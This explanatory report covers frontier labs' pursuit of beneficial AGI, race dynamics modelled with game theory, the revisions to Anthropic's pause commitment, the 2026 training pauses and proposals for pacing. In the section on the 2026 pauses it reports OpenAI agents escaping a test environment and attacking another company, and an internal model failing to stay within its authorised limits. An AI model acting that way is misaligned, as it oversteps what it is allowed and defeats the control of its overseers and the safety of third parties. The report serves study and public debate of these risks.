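# Beneficial AGI and the leading labs' strategies: what critics say is missing and what they propose instead

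## What beneficial AGI means and how the leading labs plan to reach it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work, though there is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds people in almost all cognitive work. "Beneficial AGI" means AGI whose effects are good for people in general. Nearly everyone in the field says they share this goal, including the companies trying to build such systems and the critics who don't trust those companies to do it.

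Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The debate is mostly about three of them: OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, which makes Gemini.

All three depend on scaling, which means raising capability by spending more computing power and data on training and running models. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its developers can measure how well it does so. The usual measure is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure of the next piece as a person guessing between two equally likely options. Training pushes down the logarithm of that number:

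log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(next piece, given everything before it)

Here N is the number of pieces in the text and p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures, measured on internal code that the models had not seen in training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If the logarithm is natural, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options, and the recent model's to a choice among about 2.1.

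Pachocki argued that this seemingly modest gain came with large changes in ability. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he called transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and the model at 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems. He expects more such changes between 0.68 and 0.70. He also acknowledged the measure's weaknesses. Developers use different test data, perplexity does not translate directly into performance on tasks, and a model that reasons at length before it answers gains ability without any fall in perplexity. The numbers therefore give some support to scaling as a trend within one company, but they cannot be used to determine the value at which a model becomes AGI.

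### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, guessed when people would later say AGI was created: "I think it might be about this model". OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials, Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

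Three days later Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that he had an interest in the matter, since Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre campus in Texas. Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, five months before Astra came out (Kahn, 2026).

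The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from the fact that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It also states that "[t]here is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

There are many candidate tests for AGI. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Nils Nilsson's employment test checks whether a system could do the jobs that people do for a living. The coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, so a system without a body could pass Turing's test but fail this one. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Gary Marcus, a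 cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the labs, drew up ten tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and they would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with this collection. Nobody had produced results for some of the tests. For Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The existing results were uneven.

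| Benchmark | What it measures | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automating workflows of many steps | 41.4% |

Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores because the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested it in two ways. On the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, as Diario TI explained in *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. The other setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. That run cost about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and on 96% of the levels Astra needed fewer actions than the median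 human tester. The result is impressive on either setup, but the foundation warns against treating a saturated benchmark as proof of AGI, because the benchmark's environments are closed and have fixed rules.

A different confusion arose within days of the launch, when OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. A more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it, but the news seemed to strengthen the case for Astra. The AGI Society sensibly concluded that abilities spread over several systems should not be counted as those of a single system.

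Tests can overstate or understate intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A test-taker may also fail because the procedure is unfamiliar. Ideas about what counts as intelligence change too. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told the magazine that people once saw knowing many facts as a mark of intelligence, but that encyclopedias and the internet changed their minds.

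Reviewers disagreed about whether Astra is AGI. The consultancy Forrester accepted it as an early form of AGI in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* and accused sceptics of shifting the definition towards superintelligence. According to Diario TI, Forrester's analysts admitted that Astra learns only within a session and collaborates unreliably. Marcus accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show Astra to be AGI, and distinguished the tasks Astra has failed from those nobody has tried it on.

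OpenAI's own definition makes the question a little easier to answer. Its 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Puzzles and theorems test that only indirectly. The last three rows of the table are more relevant, and Astra completes between two fifths and three quarters of the tasks in them. Without the scores of competent people on the same tasks, though, it is hard to tell from those figures whether Astra outperforms humans. The claim is therefore unproven on the Charter's definition, and Brockman himself granted in a later interview that definitions differ.

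### Where the word "beneficial" comes from

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California for a meeting that produced the 23 Asilomar principles. According to the first, research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Researchers had mostly judged success by capability, and under this principle they would also consider the effects. According to the last, people should develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity rather than for one state or organisation.

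In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The Charter ties "beneficial" to distribution as much as to safety, with a promise to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also made an unusual pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start assisting it, if that project came close to AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

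In 2019 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico called Beneficial AGI. In 2024 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI and has long led the AGI Society, started a series of summits under nearly the same name. The first took place in Panama. SingularityNET, the decentralised AI network he founded, organised the next in Istanbul in October 2025.

Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025) reviews that meeting. Goertzel said that scaling language models would not lead to AGI and that he expected a combination of different architectures to do so. He argued that open, decentralised development could ease international tensions, and he presented BGI Nexus, a community initiative to guide AGI ethically. Not all his guests agreed with him. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, said that nobody can control a superintelligence.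 On one panel, Goertzel and Max More, who favour pressing ahead, debated David Wood and Gregory Stock, who favour precaution.

Beneficial AGI is a goal that Goertzel shares with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The similarly named BGI movement is his programme for "beneficial general intelligence" that no single company or state controls. The frontier labs share the goal but in practice reject the programme.

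### The strategy as a loop

A lab that relies on scaling has to raise capital before it has anything to sell. It spends the capital on computing power, trains a model, sells access to it, and uses the revenue and the promise of a better model to raise more capital.

Each part of the loop was moving quickly in the autumn of 2026. Capital now comes from the stock market as well as from private investors, since Anthropic held its initial public offering on 19 November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. On computing power, Huang wrote in his post that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 graphics processors "coming online next". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks of the original Astra, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google a model named Neon.

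Revenue is the weak point in OpenAI's plan. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman, its chief executive, conceded that it looks "weird" for the company to buy huge amounts of computing power "while our revenue is relatively small" (Altman, 2026). He argues that for everyone to have easy access to a great deal of AI, somebody has to build the infrastructure and drive down its cost. He may be right, but in the meantime investors cover the gap between spending and revenue, expecting the next model to earn more than the last.

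OpenAI wants to add a shorter loop inside this one, in which models help to make better models directly, without waiting for customers to pay for them. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) named three current goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy while sharing the gains widely, and to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own researchers, and that within a few years AI research by AI will determine the pace of progress.

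### Why the labs say they should build it

The argument that careful people should be at the frontier dates back to OpenAI's Charter, which says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to influence what AGI does to society because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, develops the argument more fully in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he describes a dilemma. A company that refuses to build AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and a company that builds too fast is reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" is to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top.

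Two months later, Amodei (2026) gave the underlying premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed, but depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If many actors can build powerful AI anyway, he thinks it matters a good deal who is in front and how they behave. He describes one way Anthropic influences other companies through recruitment. At his request, new employees tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and those companies then take more interest in those practices.

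Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm. To run its race to the top, Anthropic also races towards superintelligence, and it draws others into both races. He argues that this isn't worth doing if the "top" is still inadequate, especially since a lab could set the example from second place. Whether he is right depends on the factual question of whether rivals would have gone just as fast without Anthropic. If so, its presence does little harm and may do some good, but if not, it has helped to create the danger that it cites as its reason for being there.

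Amodei still wants careful builders at the frontier, but he has moved some way in the critics' direction. In the September essay, he wrote that the labs must improve their models more slowly, since AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Anthropic then postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

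OpenAI's characteristic argument is for gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment. Its fullest statement of the argument is still *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023. Under this approach, a developer releases a system well short of AGI. People find out what it does well and badly, institutions adapt, and governments write rules while the stakes are fairly low. The developer learns from the failures and releases something stronger. The alternative is to hold back a powerful system until it is finished and have only one chance to get everything right. Altman says OpenAI came upon the approach through GPT-2, an early model it had worried about releasing, needlessly as it turned out. In Altman's April 2026 version of the argument, gradual release is no longer enough by itself, and OpenAI must also make safe systems and do technical work on alignment, which means getting a system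 to pursue what people intend.

The argument is good as long as society has enough time to adjust between releases. OpenAI's automated researcher would tend to shorten that time. In 2023 the company itself thought a slower approach to superintelligence would be easier to make safe, and in June 2026 Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed. Gradual release also doesn't prepare the public for models that stay inside the company, such as the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

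OpenAI qualified its position further on 30 November 2026, when Altman and Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They take this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that developers pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If people could get superintelligence only by surrendering control of the future, OpenAI would choose to go without it, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

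This partly meets a demand critics made three years earlier. The forum post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* asked the labs to tell the public that their work was dangerous, explain what particular circumstances justified it, and name the observations that would make them stop. OpenAI has now given a condition. It has proposed basing the thresholds on perplexity, but no other developer had agreed to that when Pachocki published the idea.

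Amodei, who trained as a biologist, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) lists neuroscience, economic development and global peace among the other fields that stand to gain. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) includes faster medical diagnosis and personalised teaching among its examples of benefits. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity, which reached people unevenly and changed ordinary life as access spread. These forecasts and analogies come from people who sell the product, and none of them is evidence that the cures will come on schedule. Still, few critics deny that the gains could be very large.

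Many critics deny that large gains justify haste. One commenter on the forum post wrote that the upside "isn't going anywhere, it's still there in 20 years". OpenAI said in 2023 that stopping AGI forever would be neither possible nor desirable, but this doesn't address a proposal to wait. Amodei's family history is a reason against waiting, because people who fall ill during a delay may die before a cure arrives. Whether a delay would be worthwhile depends on how much safer the world could make AI in that time, and estimates of that differ enormously.

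### The criticisms

The labs' critics mostly grant that AGI could do good. Their objections are to the route, the builders and in some cases the goal itself:

- Competition weakens caution, because a lab that slows down on its own fears losing money, staff and influence to one that does not.
- The labs' practice falls short of their promises on safety and on the harms that their products already do.
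- The company structures that were to hold the labs to their missions do not bind them when a great deal of money is at stake.
- The public did not choose AGI as a goal and has little say in whether or how anyone pursues it.
- The financial gains go mainly to a small number of owners, while everybody shares the risks.
- The labs are building systems of the wrong kind, and other designs would be safer or more likely to reach general intelligence.

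## Competition between labs and its effect on caution

The argument that competition makes AI labs less careful is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave it a mathematical form. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's s. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

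A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. Against this it must set the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams go on trimming until the gain and the cost balance, at

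s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if that comes to 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

When µ (how widely teams vary in skill) and e (the enmity between them) are both 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take every precaution, but five still run a 60% risk. A low µ raises the risk because teams then differ little in skill, and one can win by cutting corners.

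More surprisingly, information also raises the risk. For two teams at full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own capability or everyone's. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions until the runner-up would gain nothing by taking even fewer, so the risk is higher when the race is close. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, having more teams makes it more likely that the winner is skilled enough not to need to cut corners.

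The model simplifies by assuming that the teams race only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies it to schemes for sharing the winner's gains, notes that the model also assumes a disaster would harm every team equally. Teams in the model weigh only their own losses, but a real disaster would fall mostly on people outside the labs, so the model probably makes the labs' incentives look better than they are.

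### An illustration with two labs

The figures in this example are invented. Two labs each choose to be careful or fast. A careful lab has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and a fast lab a 20% chance. Labs that make the same choice each win half the time, but a fast lab beats a careful one 90% of the time. The winner gets 100, the loser 20, and a disaster leaves both with 0.

If both labs are careful, each can expect 0.95 × (half of 100 plus half of 20), which is 57. A lab that goes fast against a careful rival can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 from winning plus 0.1 × 0.95 × 20 from losing, which is 73.9. The table shows the other results, as well as the results if the loser gets 90 instead of 20.

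| Choices | Each lab expects, if the loser gets 20 | Each lab expects, if the loser gets 90 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 57 | 90.25 | 5% |
| Both fast | 48 | 76 | 20% |
| One fast, one careful | 73.9 (fast), 23.9 (careful) | 80.55 (fast), 74.3 (careful) | 18.5% |

When the loser gets 20, each lab does better by going fast, whatever the other lab does. It gets 73.9 instead of 57 if its rival is careful, and 48 instead of 23.9 if its rival is fast. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs go fast and get 48 each, though they would get 57 each if both were careful.

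When the loser gets 90, mutual caution is stable because a lab that turns hasty while its rival stays careful sees its payoff drop from 90.25 to 80.55. But mutual haste is also stable, since a lab that turns careful on its own drops from 76 to 74.3. In that situation, each lab lacks assurance that the other will be careful. On these numbers, mutual caution is stable once the loser gets at least about 65, and mutual haste stops being stable only above about 95.

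Other changes besides sharing the prize can also discourage haste. If the loser's payoff stays at 20 but fast development carries a 39% risk of disaster instead of 20%, a lab no longer gains by rushing while its rival stays careful. The same is true if cutting corners raises a lab's chance of winning only from 50% to 62%. The outcome therefore depends on how dangerous the labs think haste is and how much they think it improves their chance of winning.

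Theorists disagree about the incentives to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is each side's best choice no matter what the other does. It argues that racing also increases the risks to the side that races, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they appear, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a shared risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high.

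In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to sustain a slowdown when their capabilities are hidden, whereas Armstrong and colleagues thought it was safer for teams not to know each other's capabilities. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms deal with each other over time. A team in a single race can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how many corners to cut, but a firm that has agreed to slow down needs to see whether the other is doing the same. The labs' situation is closer to that of Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

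There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player game, and tested whether their choices depended on the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. It found that falling behind led to unsafe choices. A game is very different from a company with thousands of staff and billions in borrowed capital, but if the finding carries over, the lab in second place is more likely than the leader to develop AI unsafely.

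### What happened to the promise to pause

A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

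Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops this promise. The company now lists separately what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix adds commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. The company instead undertakes to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with some outside review, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

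Anthropic's main reason is the race argument, which it calls a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

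A second reason for the change had nothing to do with rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute for AI governance, explains that the old policy required very costly safeguards, or even a pause, at higher levels of capability, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. A commitment that gives a company a reason to misjudge its own models is a poor safeguard, and replacing it with regular reports might even leave the public better informed.

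People who had relied on the promise were still angry. One participant in the discussion of the forum post *responsible scaling policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any lab's safety promises. The sentence from 2025, taken at face value, supports these critics.

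OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Anthropic said a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

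The labs' claim that a lone pause only lets others take the lead is somewhat persuasive. In the illustration, a lab that stays careful against a fast rival gives up half of what it could otherwise expect to gain, and the chance of disaster falls only from 20% to 18.5%, because the careful lab so seldom wins. But the illustration assumes that the rival's speed is fixed. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so rivals might hurry less if Anthropic slowed down. The illustration also assumes that the careful lab loses 90% of the time, and a lab that stops for a few weeks will not lose that often.

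### The pauses of 2026

The simple version of the race argument predicts that no lab will stop on its own. In the summer of 2026, two did.

OpenAI was the first to slow down, after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said that the halt to training for deployment lasted two weeks and that its largest planned run restarted on 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities.

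Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that a week after Astra's release, Altman told his staff he was considering a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement might be hard to reach. Before the end of the month, after further breaches, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

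In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman said that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", The Free Press Journal reports, and that OpenAI often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to comparable standards. The pause is evidence against the view that competition alone determines how cautious labs are, because OpenAI stopped its most valuable work while it was competing with other labs and unsure what they were doing.

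It is easier to reconcile with the model. A lab whose own agents have just attacked a stranger has reason to sharply raise its estimate of the risk, and in the illustration a high enough risk makes caution worthwhile. It also has ordinary business reasons to stop, such as lawsuits, customers and regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the same weeks, which would have made slowing down less of a competitive disadvantage for each. The disadvantage was also limited in time, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November, although Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* noted on 1 December that it was still unclear whether the September pause had ended.

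Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model until January is better evidence that a lab can hold back without having an accident first. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also held back the general release of some new models. Earlier in the year it had withheld its Mythos model from release from February to June, which Amodei later estimated had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

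Outsiders can't easily check the delay, though. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is finished. The blog accepts that the company did delay something, because Anthropic told investors in October that it was putting off a training run for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Meanwhile, it kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

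All this is evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. It doesn't show that a lab would stay behind its competitors for a year or give up the lead permanently, and no lab has yet had to choose whether to do either.

### Proposals to slow everyone at once

If each lab hurries because the others do, the obvious remedy is to slow them all together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to set the pace of automated AI research. The letter says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

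The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow down and did not call for a pause. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. The signatories' views differed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment.

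The letter is good evidence that people at the labs feel competitive pressure, though "everyone else is racing" is also a convenient belief for an executive. It has achieved little as a remedy so far. The closest thing to an international effort is a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the United States has agreed to set up with China, which Amodei applauded in November.

Amodei's plan in the September essay has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether the lab keeps its promises. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter most for the race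 because they would give labs the assurance they lack in the second version of the illustration. Amodei thinks the agreements among companies need government help because some of them are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

Amodei says he did not want a slowdown in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone, and researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He won't accept a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter controls on advanced chip exports to prevent that, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

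Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators full access. In October Anthropic brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and in November METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Mowshowitz thinks the commitment was excellent but finds that the labs are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect and access is expensive and annoying to arrange. This is predictable, since a lab has more to fear from a leak when the race is closer.

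In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called for laws that require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and that limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The main limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much more capable model to develop its successor. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment and will exempt work on alignment and security.

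Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless that Anthropic proposed to wait only 14 days before putting each new model to work on the next. He had earlier compared the labs to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who is doing 90 km/h and proposes to slow to 50, and he now thought the proposed speed was closer to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous point. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei says would make the difference. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on the next one, and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

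OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and Brockman say that shared standards for passing their capability thresholds would keep cautious labs from being at a competitive disadvantage. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that OpenAI relies on an agreement among labs and doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Amodei would instead give public agencies or licensed outsiders the power to block training or deployment. His proposal deals better with competitive pressure, because an agreement without penalties leaves each lab with the same incentive to race ahead.

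It is also unclear whether competition is the labs' real objection to stopping. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, the race is the obstacle, and better coordination could remove it. If he would oppose even that pause, because he thinks AI can be built safely and its benefits are too great to postpone, coordination will not produce one, and the disagreement is about the size of the risk.

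### The White House accord and binding law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards on their models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

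There has been modest progress since then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the companies set when they met administration officials on 3 December. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January. A federal task force on AI, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That puts the report in early February.

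The accord does not limit how fast a lab may go. It also does not change what a lab gains by winning the race or gets if it loses, so a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would still be in one. The accord might help labs that would willingly be careful if they could be sure the others would be too. But the auditors' findings would have to be comparable across companies, and they may not be if different auditors use different methods.

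Binding law could make haste less attractive whatever rivals do, because companies would risk a fine or a ban. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Because these duties apply to every such company, being careful puts a company at less of a disadvantage, but the Act does not set a pace for research.

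Most American AI law has come from the states, but whether that will continue is in dispute, and Congress could pass a federal law that stops states from making their own. Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes with approval, wants any federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with it. Mowshowitz doubts that reporting duties will restrain a lab that means to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one it actually uses. A lab would find it harder to comply with a waiting period only on paper, provided that somebody outside the lab could see when a model had finished training and what the lab was using it for.

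## How the labs' conduct scores: safety practice, harms and incidents

If competition makes the labs less careful, the effects should show in their safety work and in how their products affect people. The fullest attempt to grade that conduct is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It is the fourth edition since November 2024 and was still the latest listed on the institute's website at the start of December.

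### How the index produces a grade

The index covers nine companies: the three main labs, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and France's Mistral. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then volunteered to grade it, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal.

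Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain, though some don't grade every domain. The institute sets no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. Grades range from 4.3 points for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' points within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
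|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
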